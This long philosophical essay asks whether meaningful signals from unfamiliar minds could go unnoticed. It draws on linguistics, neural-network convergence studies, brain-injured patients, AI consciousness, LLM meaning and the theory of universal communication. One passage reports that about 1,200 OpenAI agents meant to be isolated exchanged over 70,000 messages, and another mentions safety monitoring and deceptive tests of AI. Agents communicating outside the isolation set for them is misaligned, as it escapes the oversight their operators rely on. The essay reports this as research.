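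Nagel's example supports a partial gap better than a total one. The nine-year-olds could talk to a physicist about lunch, and they would recognise a lecture on relativity as speech even though they couldn't follow it. For a total gap, the two sides would need to have no subject they could both talk about.

The first step of Davidson's argument also threatens Bennett less than it seems to, because a signal need not be a sentence. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined people whose speech-like sounds have no regular connection to what they do, but whose actions become confused if we gag them. He thought there was too little regularity for the sounds to count as a language. But gagging someone is much like Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test, and the confusion would show that the sounds did something for these people, even if we could not translate any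 of the sounds.

Biologists who study animal calls are often in this position, but they can experiment by playing sounds to the animals, which nobody can do with a distant source of radio waves. If the gap were total, we could not confirm from our side that Bennett was right about unnoticed intelligences, even if he was.

### What if a lion could talk?

Wittgenstein also wrote in the *Investigations*, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) takes this to mean that a lion's goals, instincts and perceived reality are so unlike ours that we wouldn't understand it even if it spoke English.

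Just before the remark about the lion, Wittgenstein observes that a traveller in a country with very strange traditions may master the language and still not understand the inhabitants. The lion is a more extreme case, so Wittgenstein agrees with Bennett that understanding requires more than shared words.

Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a talking lion does not support the idea that we could fail to notice a signal, because we would know that the lion was talking. The remark is also a single sentence with no argument, and it seems exaggerated. Lions, like people, get thirsty, guard their young and avoid injury. If a lion said that there was water behind the hill, a thirsty person could go and look, much as honey hunters follow a honeyguide without sharing its taste for wax. We might not understand the lion when it talked about things that lions care about and people don't.

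Davidson's argument allows for this kind of partial gap. He accepted that one language can have a simple word for something that can't be expressed in another, and that we can identify such gaps when we can translate enough of the rest of the language. If bumblebees had a word for the electric charge on a flower, we could use a meter to find out when it applied. If we couldn't translate another of their words at all, we would still have reason to think it meant something, provided we understood the words around it.

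### Would aliens think as we do?

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that people and extraterrestrials could converse if the extraterrestrials were willing to co-operate, because both would think in similar ways. He gave two reasons.

First, every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and needs ideas such as *object*, *cause* and *goal* to manage them. If a scene has 50 features, they can be combined in about a quadrillion ways. An animal that did not group features into objects would never meet the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience.

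Minsky's second reason was that simple ideas have few close alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow worked through the simplest Turing machines, which are abstract computers that follow short lists of rules. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting were all, in effect, counting by repeatedly adding one symbol to a string.

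Minsky reasoned that if evolution also tries simple processes first, growing minds should discover counting long before any alternative to it. Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. If we leave out the number 4 and decide that 2 + 2 = 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once we have repaired everything else, we have only renamed the old numbers.

This suggests an answer to Quine. Minsky argued that if two meanings of a word are outwardly indistinguishable, one will probably be far more complicated than the other, so two people will both have learned the simpler one. "Rabbit" seems simpler than "attached rabbit parts". But simplicity depends on vocabulary, as Bennett later argued. A creature that perceived the world in brief flashes might find stages of rabbits simpler than rabbits.

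Minsky called his arguments "very weak". He conceded that communication might be impossible with beings who had evolved far beyond us and no longer shared our concerns, although they might still keep track of space and time. He also expected the argument to fail for complicated ideas, which can have many variations.

In the same 1985 book, *Extraterrestrials*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that alien science could differ greatly from ours, even under the same laws of nature, because what scientists discover depends on their senses, needs and questions. He imagined jellyfish-like creatures in a soupy sea with few solid objects to measure. They might compare quantities without using numbers, and their geometry might describe how things connect rather than lengths and angles.

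Minsky and Rescher disagree less than they seem to, because Minsky's argument is strongest for the simplest ideas and Rescher's is about what a civilisation builds from them. Rescher's jellyfish might be able to count but have little use for counting. Shared arithmetic would help us recognise a signal only if the signal contained some arithmetic, and Bennett's senders have no reason to include any for our benefit.

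### Do hard tasks have only one solution?

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins have a more general argument for expecting minds to be alike. They argue that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions to a harder task are likely to be more alike. They call this the *contravariance principle*. For example, many very different networks could tell a circle from a square, but far fewer could recognise a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs.

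Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved a version of this for neural networks. A network processes its input in layers, each made up of many simple units. Two layers are *weakly* aligned if a simple mathematical transformation turns one's activity into the other's, and *strongly* aligned if their individual units match. A task is hard, in their sense, if it forces a layer to use many of its units. They showed that if two networks without redundant units are weakly aligned at the final layer, then their earlier layers are strongly aligned too, apart from exceptions that have probability zero among randomly chosen networks. If the earlier layers differed, the later ones would magnify the difference until the final layers were no longer weakly aligned.

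As Yamins and Nayebi say, we still need to test whether real networks and brains have so little redundancy. Training might also lead networks towards the rare exceptions, although Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it should.

Experiments on small networks support the principle in part. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks. Networks trained on harder tasks had more similar activity but less similar weights. Many different sets of weights can carry out the same computation, so an observer who compared only the weights would miss the similarity.

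Another pair of studies suggests that the usual solution to a task may not be the only one. In *context-dependent integration*, a network receives two noisy streams of input and has to add up the one that a cue indicates. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks solved three other tasks in substantially different ways, but varied much less on this one. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), every network given the same kind of task found the familiar solution under ordinary training. When researchers penalised networks for resembling one that had already learned the task, they solved it another way, using rhythmic activity. The earlier agreement therefore came at least partly from how people usually train networks, and an intelligence with a different history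 might have found the other solution.

Even if hard tasks did have very few solutions, that would not make agents with different tasks converge on similar solutions. Few keys fit a complicated lock, but those keys are no more likely to open a different complicated lock. Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. By that definition, our task and an alien's might not be comparable.

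### Do different networks end up alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks come to resemble one another even when their tasks differ. A network *represents* each input as a list of numbers, and it treats two inputs as similar if their lists are similar. Huh and colleagues propose that as networks improve, they converge on one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are likewise partial records of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should arrive at much the same model of it.

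They offer three reasons to expect this. A network that performs many tasks has fewer possible solutions than one that performs few, a larger network is more likely to find the best solution, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions.

Their main test used photographs from Wikipedia with their captions. For each photograph, they listed the ten others that a vision network treated as most similar. They did the same for the captions with a language model, and counted how many items appeared on both lists. Better language models agreed more with vision networks, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, or between one and two matches in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or mostly disagreement.

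Other researchers have since found support for the hypothesis. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), vision and language networks trained on separate data agreed on subtle distinctions that people also make.

Critics have mostly questioned how to measure agreement. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that some measures give larger networks higher scores even when the networks have no real similarity. Wider networks produce more chance similarity, and deeper ones have more layers to compare, so their best match tends to score higher. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions among the photographs and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled pairs produced.

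The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision networks then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 under one common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 under the measure based on nearest neighbours. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how they arrange the whole collection.

Koepke and colleagues found that even the agreement about neighbours is rough. The original test had only 1,024 photographs, so an item could count as a close neighbour because nothing closer was available. With 15 million items, the agreement between one vision network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Some drop is expected, because matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is much harder than matching ten out of 1,024. But pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language models, still scored between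 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

In a large collection, the two networks can have different but reasonable closest matches for the same photograph of a car. The vision network's may be another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement did not fall as the collection grew. More detailed captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. The networks therefore share broad categories but organise the details differently, which Koepke and colleagues compare to overlapping Umwelten.

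Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, make a similar criticism in mathematical terms. They rank kinds of agreement by strength and find that the hypothesis is about the strongest kind but is based on evidence for one of the weakest.

Some similarity also has nothing to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to the models' shared design and the statistics of human language, not to a common model of reality. The comparison is not decisive, since two untrained networks may look alike simply by passing on similarities already present in the text. But it shows that a high score alone is not evidence of shared knowledge.

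### Networks with human teachers

These networks are a poor substitute for minds with other tasks, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions. Both record what people can see and think worth recording, and rarely include things like the electric field of a flower. If vision and language networks both represent cars as a category, this may be because cars exist, because people care about cars, or both. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to make AI resemble human thinking, which could make systems converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also limit their argument to systems that do many tasks well. A system that only predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that only keeps a car in its lane.

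Vision and language networks organise the details of the world differently, even though both learn from the same human world. We expect a mind with other senses and needs to differ from ours at least as much, though it might share some broad categories if it lived among the same objects.

A better experiment would put artificial agents in one environment, give them different senses and goals, and measure how alike their representations became. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports a partial version of this, in which networks learning to predict the same environment converged, within limits set by their design. But these networks all had the same task, so the study doesn't show what happens when goals differ. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to include what a system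 uses its representations for.

Even minds that represented the world identically could fail to recognise each other's signals. The Hanabi agents trained separately misread each other's hints even though they were playing the same game. Two agents who both have the concept of a rabbit still have to learn that "gavagai" means rabbit.

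## What is at stake when a meaningful signal is taken for mindless?

The sixth step of Bennett's argument is that a signal can mean nothing to us and still imply something we care about. Bennett writes that we would "by definition" be uninterested in such a signal. But we might be uninterested only because we don't know what it implies and could find out, like Grice's speaker, to whom the measles spots meant nothing.

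### A link nobody has learned

In the fire example, Agent A knew that the flash raised the probability of a fire from 5% to 50%. Suppose Agent E has the same payoffs and sees the flash just as well, but does not know that it is linked to fire. E stays where it is, so the flash has no decision value for E. Once E learns the link, the flash is worth 4 to E, as it is to A.

E can learn the link by counting how often a fire follows a flash. Suppose E starts by giving the link a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. Each time a fire follows a flash, the odds of a link rise tenfold, because a fire is ten times as likely if the link is real. Each time no fire follows, the odds fall by nearly half. After six flashes, three of them followed by fires, the probability of a link is about 13%. After ten flashes, five of them followed by fires, it is about 80%.

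A fire would be ten times as bad for E as leaving, so E should leave whenever the chance of a fire is above 10%. That chance passes 10% once the probability of a link passes about 11%. E should therefore leave at the seventh flash, even though it still thinks the apparent link is probably a coincidence.

By then E knows nothing about what produces the flashes. If someone is sending them, E may never find out who or why, but it can still get out in time. People used the moon to predict the tides long before anyone could explain the connection. So the danger in step 6 comes from a link we have not learned yet. This is a narrower claim than saying there are meanings we could never grasp, and a link we have not learned is easier to do something about.

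An agent that learns by counting, though, has to live through the event before it can predict it. E sat through three fires before it had reason to leave. This kind of learning can't work for an event that can happen only once, such as Bennett's own example of an intelligence that destroys humanity for incomprehensible reasons. To see that coming, we might have to work out what the intelligence was trying to do, and Bennett thinks we couldn't. His worry about incomprehensible purposes is therefore strongest for dangers without precedent. Even then, we might recognise the means without understanding the motive, just as someone who sees a bulldozer heading for a house can tell what is about to happen without knowing what the developer wants to build.

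In 2023 Bennett applied the same worry to machines. If we built an AI system with feelings not quite like ours, it might mean what it said, and we might still understand it only partly or not at all. But even if we misread its intentions, we would notice the events that affected us and could look for what usually came before them, as E did.

### Behaviour that looked like a mistake

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

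The commentators understood AlphaGo's task, since they knew the rules and knew that it was playing to win. They misjudged the move because AlphaGo had found a different solution. It had first learned from human games, then improved by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. So behaviour can look senseless to experts even when the other party has the same goal they would have in its place.

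But some moves that look like mistakes are mistakes. According to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), AlphaGo went wrong at move 79 of the fourth game and lost. Lee had just played a move that commentators called brilliant. Google estimated that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's move 37, and gave the same figure for Lee's move. A move's rarity is therefore little help in judging whether there is a good reason for it. In Go, observers can wait for the result, but even that may not show whether a move was a mistake. Early in the fifth game, AlphaGo made another move that looked like a mistake, and it still won.

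Move 37 is relevant to how people judge unfamiliar behaviour, although it was not a signal, since AlphaGo did not play it to tell anyone anything. Doctors have to make such judgements about patients who do not respond after a severe brain injury but may be trying to.

### Patients who could not show that they understood

A doctor at the bedside asks the patient to do something simple, such as move a hand. A patient who does nothing may not have understood, or may have understood but been unable to move. In 2006, researchers reported on a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, in which patients are awake but apparently unaware. When the researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking around her house, a scanner showed activity in the same brain areas as in healthy volunteers.

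In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) looked for this ability in a much larger group of 353 adults at six centres, 241 of whom had shown no response to commands at the bedside. The researchers asked the patients to do mental tasks, such as imagining opening and closing a hand, and recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), electroencephalography (EEG) or both. The recordings showed a response to the commands in 60 of the 241 patients (25%).

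These responses are signals by any definition we have used. The patients produced them because someone asked for them, and nobody could have noticed them without the equipment.

The tests also missed many patients. Another 112 people in the study could follow commands at the bedside, but only 43 of them (38%) responded on fMRI or EEG. The tasks require a patient to concentrate for minutes, and the researchers had set their criteria to avoid false positives. If the tests were equally likely to miss this ability in the unresponsive group, and gave no false positives, about 65% of that group could follow commands. This is only a rough guess, because the two groups may differ in other ways, the share of unresponsive patients who responded ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, and fMRI and EEG agreed with each other little better than chance.

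Missing a patient's signals can have serious consequences. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) cites a study in which, a year after injury, patients with hidden responses were more than four times as likely as other unresponsive patients to be able to manage without a carer for at least eight hours a day. A family deciding whether to continue life support would want to know this. Hawkins also describes a patient who showed no sign of following commands in an fMRI test, but who later recovered further and reported that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

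These cases show that meaningful activity can look mindless, but they don't support Bennett's explanation of why. The patients had lived human lives, and many still understood human language but lacked a way to show it. Their similarity to other people also made the tests possible, because researchers could expect a patient who imagined playing tennis to use much the same brain areas as a healthy volunteer. They couldn't expect this of an unfamiliar kind of mind.

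Artificial agents can also communicate where people do not expect it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026. The messages were evidently readable once people looked at them, since the investigators could describe the projects that the agents had organised through them.

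### Minds too strange to judge

When a doctor misses a patient's response, the patient suffers most. A missed signal can therefore matter because it contains information about its sender, even if it contains none about our own safety. Decision value covers this if we care what happens to the sender. People who judged the cries of bonobo infants by their pitch misread how distressed the infants were, but they at least knew that an infant ape can be distressed. We might not know whether a less familiar kind of sender can be distressed at all.

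*Conscious Exotica* (2016), an essay by the AI and cognitive robotics researcher Murray Shanahan, discusses such senders. It arranges possible minds by how human-like their behaviour is and how much capacity for consciousness they have. The "exotica" would be conscious beings whose behaviour is very unlike ours. Shanahan draws on Wittgenstein to argue that we come to treat something as conscious by spending time with it and finding purpose in what it does, rather than by inferring something hidden inside it. If a being's behaviour remained impossible to understand, we would have no basis for calling it conscious or for denying that it is.

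On Shanahan's view, it is unclear whether there would then be any further fact for us to get wrong. Nagel would say there is, since he held that there could be something it is like to be a creature that we could never understand. In practice, both views suggest that we should try to interact with a system before we dismiss it as mindless, because watching from a distance may not be enough to find the purpose in what it does.

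In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch described two opposing problems. Many people will attribute human-like consciousness to chatbots that are only imitating human conversation. But AI systems might also develop a profoundly alien form of consciousness, and our theories are too immature to tell us whether they have. One possibility he considered is that consciousness flickers briefly each time a language model produces a piece of text, with no lasting subject connecting the flickers. In that case, a user who felt sorry for a chatbot character could be wrong about the character and still be dealing with something conscious, though the character's words would be a poor guide to it.

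Experts disagree widely about the probability that current language models are conscious. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán, Shanahan and colleagues (2026) built a model that combines theories of consciousness with evidence about a particular system. The theories differ on whether consciousness depends on what a system does, how it computes, its physical structure or whether it has a living body. When they applied the model to current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how much weight they gave each theory and how they read the evidence. They stress that this spread shows how sensitive the answer is to assumptions and is not a measured range.

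They also describe the harm each mistake could do. If AI systems are conscious and we deny it, the suffering could be vast, because people can copy the systems and run them at high speed. If AI systems are not conscious and we treat them as if they were, we may take resources away from people and animals who need them. We may also forbid the close monitoring and deceptive tests that help developers keep AI systems safe.

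### Finding meaning that isn't there

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist in typed conversations. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (Bonard, 2024) explains how it worked. ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords, so that a mention of the user's mother might prompt a request to hear more about the family. It also turned users' words into questions by swapping "I" for "you" and "my" for "your". When it found no keyword, it went back to something the user had typed earlier. The role helped because a therapist can respond to a story about boats with "Tell me more about boats" without seeming ignorant of them.

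Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He was startled that such a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

Anyone could confirm that ELIZA understood nothing by reading its code, which is about 200 lines long. Bonard points out that this method does not work for large language models. Researchers know the models' design and can inspect every weight, but they can't yet follow how billions of weights produce an answer.

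Bennett had earlier warned that people might overlook meaning in unfamiliar signals. In the 2023 paper, Bennett argued that people were also finding meaning in language models that had none. Bennett compares a person talking to a language model with a cat that attacks its own reflection. The model reflects our language back at us, and we attribute motives to the reflection. Bennett adds that the output can still be useful. The argument is consistent with the earlier warning, because both mistakes come from judging a mind by how human its behaviour looks.

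Some of Bennett's evidence is out of date. He cited models' trouble with arithmetic, and a chatbot that found several professions and hobbies listed under one person's name and concluded that they belonged to different people. Hassabis reports that a version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Bennett's main argument, that language models lack feelings and so have nothing that drives them, does not depend on such failures. But he also writes that reward functions can stand in for feelings if we leave aside what feelings are like from the inside, and developers do train language models with rewards. By his own account, a model might therefore mean something by its words, though not what we would mean by them. It would then be an example of the incomprehensible organism he warns about.

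Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach Bennett's conclusion with a different argument. They argue that words have a definite meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the flying kind and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she is referring to it. Most people would still say that her statement was false, so her intention must determine which kind of bat the word refers to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models can have such intentions, because they learn from text alone and have no information about the things that words stand for.

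They answer several philosophers who disagree:

- Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a person who has merely come across the name "Peano" can refer to the mathematician by relying on how others use it, and that a language model might do the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that relying on others in this way also takes an intention.
- Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that a name refers to whatever is the main source of the information a system associates with it, so no intention is needed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a language model has one representation of the name "Muhammad". If most of its information came from texts about the boxer, it would refer to the boxer even when telling another Muhammad his credit score.
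- Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a word can get its meaning from its role in reasoning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can have the same structure as the word "and" without meaning anything.
- Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald point out that a photocopy of a book is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this for copies, which preserve what an author wrote, but not for a model's new sentences.

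The objection about Muhammad is weaker than it looks because a language model's representation of a name depends on context. The model starts with the same numbers each time the name appears, but its later layers change them to fit the surrounding text, so the boxer and the bank customer end up with different representations. A model that has written about a bat in a window will also usually go on to write about wings or cricket, but not both. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the later sentences are as meaningless as the first, but we find out which bat a person has in mind in much the same way, from what they say next.

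Bonard argues that a model trained only to predict the next word might still develop other goals, such as working out what a writer intended, because that would improve its predictions. He doesn't claim that this has happened. He proposes giving AI systems the kind of tests that psychologists use to study communication in people, because intuition can mislead us. A fluent program may fool us, as ELIZA fooled its users, or we may refuse to credit a machine with an ability just because it is a machine.

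This dispute makes little practical difference to most readers, because an accurate answer is just as useful for making a decision whether or not the model meant anything by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn true things from language models by treating the output *as if* it had a meaning. They compare this to reading a sentence that an ant has accidentally traced in the sand, though a model's answers are far more reliable than such a sentence.

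The dispute matters more when a model's words are about the model itself, such as "I will not delete the file" or "I want this conversation to end." We can check whether statements about its future actions predict its behavior without a theory of meaning. Statements about its feelings are much harder to check.

### When to look closer

Someone who investigates every odd pattern will waste a great deal of effort, and someone who investigates none will miss whatever is there. Suppose that 1% of odd streams of data are meaningful, and that a test picks out 80% of those but also gives a false alarm for 5% of the rest. For 10,000 streams, the results would be:

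| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful streams | 80 | 20 |
| Meaningless streams | 495 | 9,405 |
| Share that is meaningful | 14% | 0.2% |

Most of the alarms are false, even though the test is fairly good, because meaningless streams far outnumber meaningful ones. If only one stream in a million were meaningful, there would be about 62,500 false alarms for each real one.

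Whether a 14% chance is worth following up depends on how the loss from missing a meaningful stream compares with the effort of a closer look. If a closer look always settles the question, it is worthwhile when the chance of finding something, multiplied by that loss, exceeds the effort. An observer should therefore examine the positive streams if the loss is more than about seven times the effort, and the negative streams too if it is more than about 470 times the effort. Above that second threshold, the test is pointless because the observer should examine every stream anyway.

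How strict the test should be also depends on how much harm a missed stream does compared with the effort of a closer look. A stricter version might detect only 40% of meaningful streams and raise false alarms for 0.5% of the rest. Almost half of its alarms would be real, and it would require about 485 fewer closer looks, but it would miss 40 more meaningful streams. The stricter test is better only if avoiding about 12 closer looks matters more than detecting one more meaningful stream.

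Running the original test twice can help too. If the two results were independent, 72% of the streams that tested positive both times would be meaningful. But an observer who wrongly assumes that the sender thinks like a human may make the same mistake both times, and then the second test adds little.

The same calculation gives a much higher figure for unresponsive patients. Suppose that a quarter of them can follow commands, and that the test detects 38% of those and gives a false alarm for 5% of the others. About 18% of the patients with a negative result would be able to follow commands, compared with 0.2% of the dismissed streams. A negative result is therefore a poor reason to treat a patient as unaware.

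Hawkins argues that doctors should presume that such patients are conscious, whatever the scan shows, because it is morally worse to deny a conscious person's personhood than to attribute personhood to someone who is unconscious. How likely awareness must be to justify an action can still vary with the action, and doctors can talk to patients or give them pain relief without settling whether they are aware. Talking to a patient or playing familiar music has almost no downside, so even a small chance of awareness justifies it. Pain relief needs more thought because it can make a patient less alert and interfere with rehabilitation, but Hawkins thinks doctors should strongly consider it for all of these patients.

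The same precaution is harder to apply to AI systems, because the probability of consciousness is in dispute and some protections are burdensome. Some would be worth giving to a conscious system but wasteful for one that is not. If the probability is 0.01, such a protection is justified only if wrongly withholding it would be more than 99 times as bad as wrongly giving it. If the probability is 0.8, it is justified even if wrongly giving it would be almost four times as bad as wrongly withholding it. The range Chandaria and colleagues obtained therefore supports opposite decisions about many protections, though probably not about the least burdensome ones.

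These calculations also require a rough estimate of how many meaningful signals a test misses. Bodien and colleagues could estimate this because some patients visibly followed commands at the bedside. Someone searching radio data could hide artificial messages in it and count how many the search found. Both methods measure how well a test detects known kinds of signal. Nobody has examples of the signals Bennett is worried about, so a test could detect known signals reliably and still miss all of these.

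## How can two unlike parties begin to understand each other?

Bennett claims in step 3 of his argument that two parties can communicate only if they have arrived at roughly the same solution to roughly the same task. The Hanabi agents' misreading of strangers' hints seems to support this claim, but those agents could not keep learning after training. Parties that can keep trying and learning may be able to start with much less in common.

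### Trying one interpretation after another

In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) asked what a human called Bob could gain if an extraterrestrial called Alice contacted him by radio and they had no language in common. They assumed that Bob wants to solve a hard computational problem, and that Alice can solve it and is willing to help.

Suppose Bob wants to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. To keep the example small, suppose also that Alice has understood the question. She replies with two strings of high and low beeps, which Bob writes down as 1000011 and 1100101. He guesses that they are binary numbers, but he does not know which end to read from or which beep stands for 1. So he tries one reading after another and multiplies the results:

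| How Bob reads the beeps | Numbers | Product |
|---|---|---|
| As written, largest digit first | 67 and 101 | 6,767 |
| The same, with 0 and 1 swapped | 60 and 26 | 1,560 |
| As written, smallest digit first | 97 and 83 | 8,051 |

The third reading gives the right product, so Bob stops. He only needed a way to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and didn't need to know anything about Alice's senses or motives. A mistaken reading that happened to produce two numbers with the right product would have worked just as well for him.

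In the full theory, Bob does not know how to put his question either, so he tries strategies that cover both asking and listening. Many answers are also harder to check than a product. For these, Bob can use an interactive proof, in which he asks random questions that would probably expose a wrong answer. Juba and Sudan proved that if Alice is sufficiently powerful and helpful, Bob can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. For problems outside this class, no single method works with every helpful Alice, because Bob cannot reliably rule out misinterpretations.

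Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, extended this result to goals of every kind. They call the party with the goal the *user* and the other party the *server*. One of their examples is a computer that has to print a page on an unfamiliar printer without knowing which file format the printer accepts. The theory makes two main assumptions:

- **The server is helpful.** At least one strategy would achieve the user's goal with this server, even if the user does not know which.
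- **The user can sense progress.** The user has a check that exposes a failing strategy, perhaps after a delay, and does not keep rejecting one that works.

The main theorem is that if these conditions hold for every server in some class, a single *universal* strategy achieves the goal with all of them. The user lists the possible strategies, tries the first, and moves on to the next when the check shows no progress. So if a printer works with some other computer, ours can learn to use it too, provided that we can see what comes out.

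Goldreich and colleagues proved that, for goals that only have to be achieved once, a universal strategy is impossible without sensing. Juba's *Compatibility among Diversity* describes a form of sensing as inherently necessary once the possible partners are diverse enough.

The assumption that the server is helpful is stronger than it may appear, because the server has to remain helpful after all the user's failed attempts. A printer usually still works after failed attempts, but an unfamiliar intelligence might not let us try again if it mistook a garbled greeting for a threat.

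### What the search costs

The universal strategy can be extremely slow. Bob had two yes-or-no questions to settle about the beeps, so he had only four readings to try. Each further question doubles the number, so there are 2ᵏ possible interpretations that take *k* bits to describe. At a thousand tries a second, trying them all would take:

| Length of the interpretation | Number of possibilities | Time to try them all |
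|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | About 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion | 35 years |
| 60 bits | About 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 million years |

Any strategy will show this exponential growth with some servers. Goldreich and colleagues considered a server that ignores any message that does not begin with its password. They proved that for any user strategy, some password of *k* bits makes it fail at least 2^((k−3)/2) times, which is about a million times for 43 bits.

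The search may be much shorter in practice, because most languages are not designed to keep strangers out. Suppose an unknown language has 100 words for 100 things Bob can already recognise. There are about 2⁵²⁵ ways to match the words to the things, far too many for him to try. But if he could test one word at a time, he would need fewer than 5,000 tries. Goldreich and colleagues conjecture that some natural classes of server allow a similar reduction, with an overhead that grows in proportion to the length of the interpretation.

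Shared expectations also shorten the search. Juba and Sudan (2010), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, point out that printers may expect a certain kind of file to begin with the characters "%!PS-Adobe". This is a password of a sort, but its designers expected anyone in the business to know it. Juba and Sudan describe each side's expectations as probabilities for the strategies that a user might adopt. To find the *overlap* between the two sides, they take the smaller of the two probabilities for each strategy and add these up. For example, if a user gives format A a probability of 90% and format B 10%, and the printer's designer expected everyone to use B, the overlap is 0.1. They proved that

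time needed ≤ a polynomial in (T / overlap)

where T is the average time that the server takes with the users it was designed for. A polynomial grows far more slowly than an exponential. If it were a square, for instance, halving the overlap would quadruple the time. So even slight agreement about what is natural can turn a hopeless search into a manageable one.

### How much of step 3 survives?

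Given these results, two parties do not need similar solutions before they start. The search gets gradually shorter as their solutions overlap more, so the overlap does not have to reach a threshold. With no overlap, however, the search may take too long to finish.

The parties can also have different goals. Juba and Sudan (2009), in *Universal Semantic Communication II*, propose that communication is feasible if the parties' goals are "verifiable and compatible". Honeyguides and honey hunters meet both conditions, since either party can see whether they have reached a nest. Goldreich and colleagues also consider two parties that each have a goal and use a universal strategy. Both succeed if each party's strategy is also helpful to the other.

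Step 2 of Bennett's argument assumes that others see the world as we do. The theory suggests a more cautious way to use this assumption. Goldreich and colleagues advise the user to try the most likely interpretations first, so we could begin by treating a stranger as someone like us. This saves time if we are right and does limited harm if we are wrong, as long as we check the assumption and are prepared to give it up.

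But the theorem does not help the eavesdroppers in Bennett's scenario, because it requires a server that responds to the user, and Bennett's senders do not know that we are listening. It also does not help a user who cannot detect the server's signals. If a server replied only by changing an electric field, no strategy would let a person without a meter use it to achieve anything, so by definition the server would not be helpful to that person.

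Success also does not show that the user has understood the server. Juba and Sudan imagine that Alice and Bob have learned each other's words, except that they have swapped "left" with "right", "clockwise" with "counter-clockwise" and so on. Their conversation might make perfect sense to both of them, much as several translations of "gavagai" can fit everything that Quine's speakers do. Juba and Sudan count any interaction that looks exactly like success as a success, but accept that it does not prove Bob has learned Alice's language.

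This does not matter for Bob's purpose, because he only wants the factors, but it would if he needed to predict what Alice will do next. He could get correct answers from her for years without learning why she gives them, and Bennett thinks we need to know her reasons in order to understand her.

### Translating without a dictionary

Someone who can only listen might still test a translation by checking whether it makes sense as a whole. Software can already translate between some human languages without training on texts translated from one to the other. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask whether the same could work for sperm whales.

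They illustrate the idea with sentences about which animals eat which:

- **English:** sharks eat salmon; salmon eat herring; sharks eat sharks; herring eat mysidacea (small shrimp-like animals).
- **Welsh:** *bwytaodd siarc siarc; bwytaodd eog bennog; bwytaodd siarc eog.*

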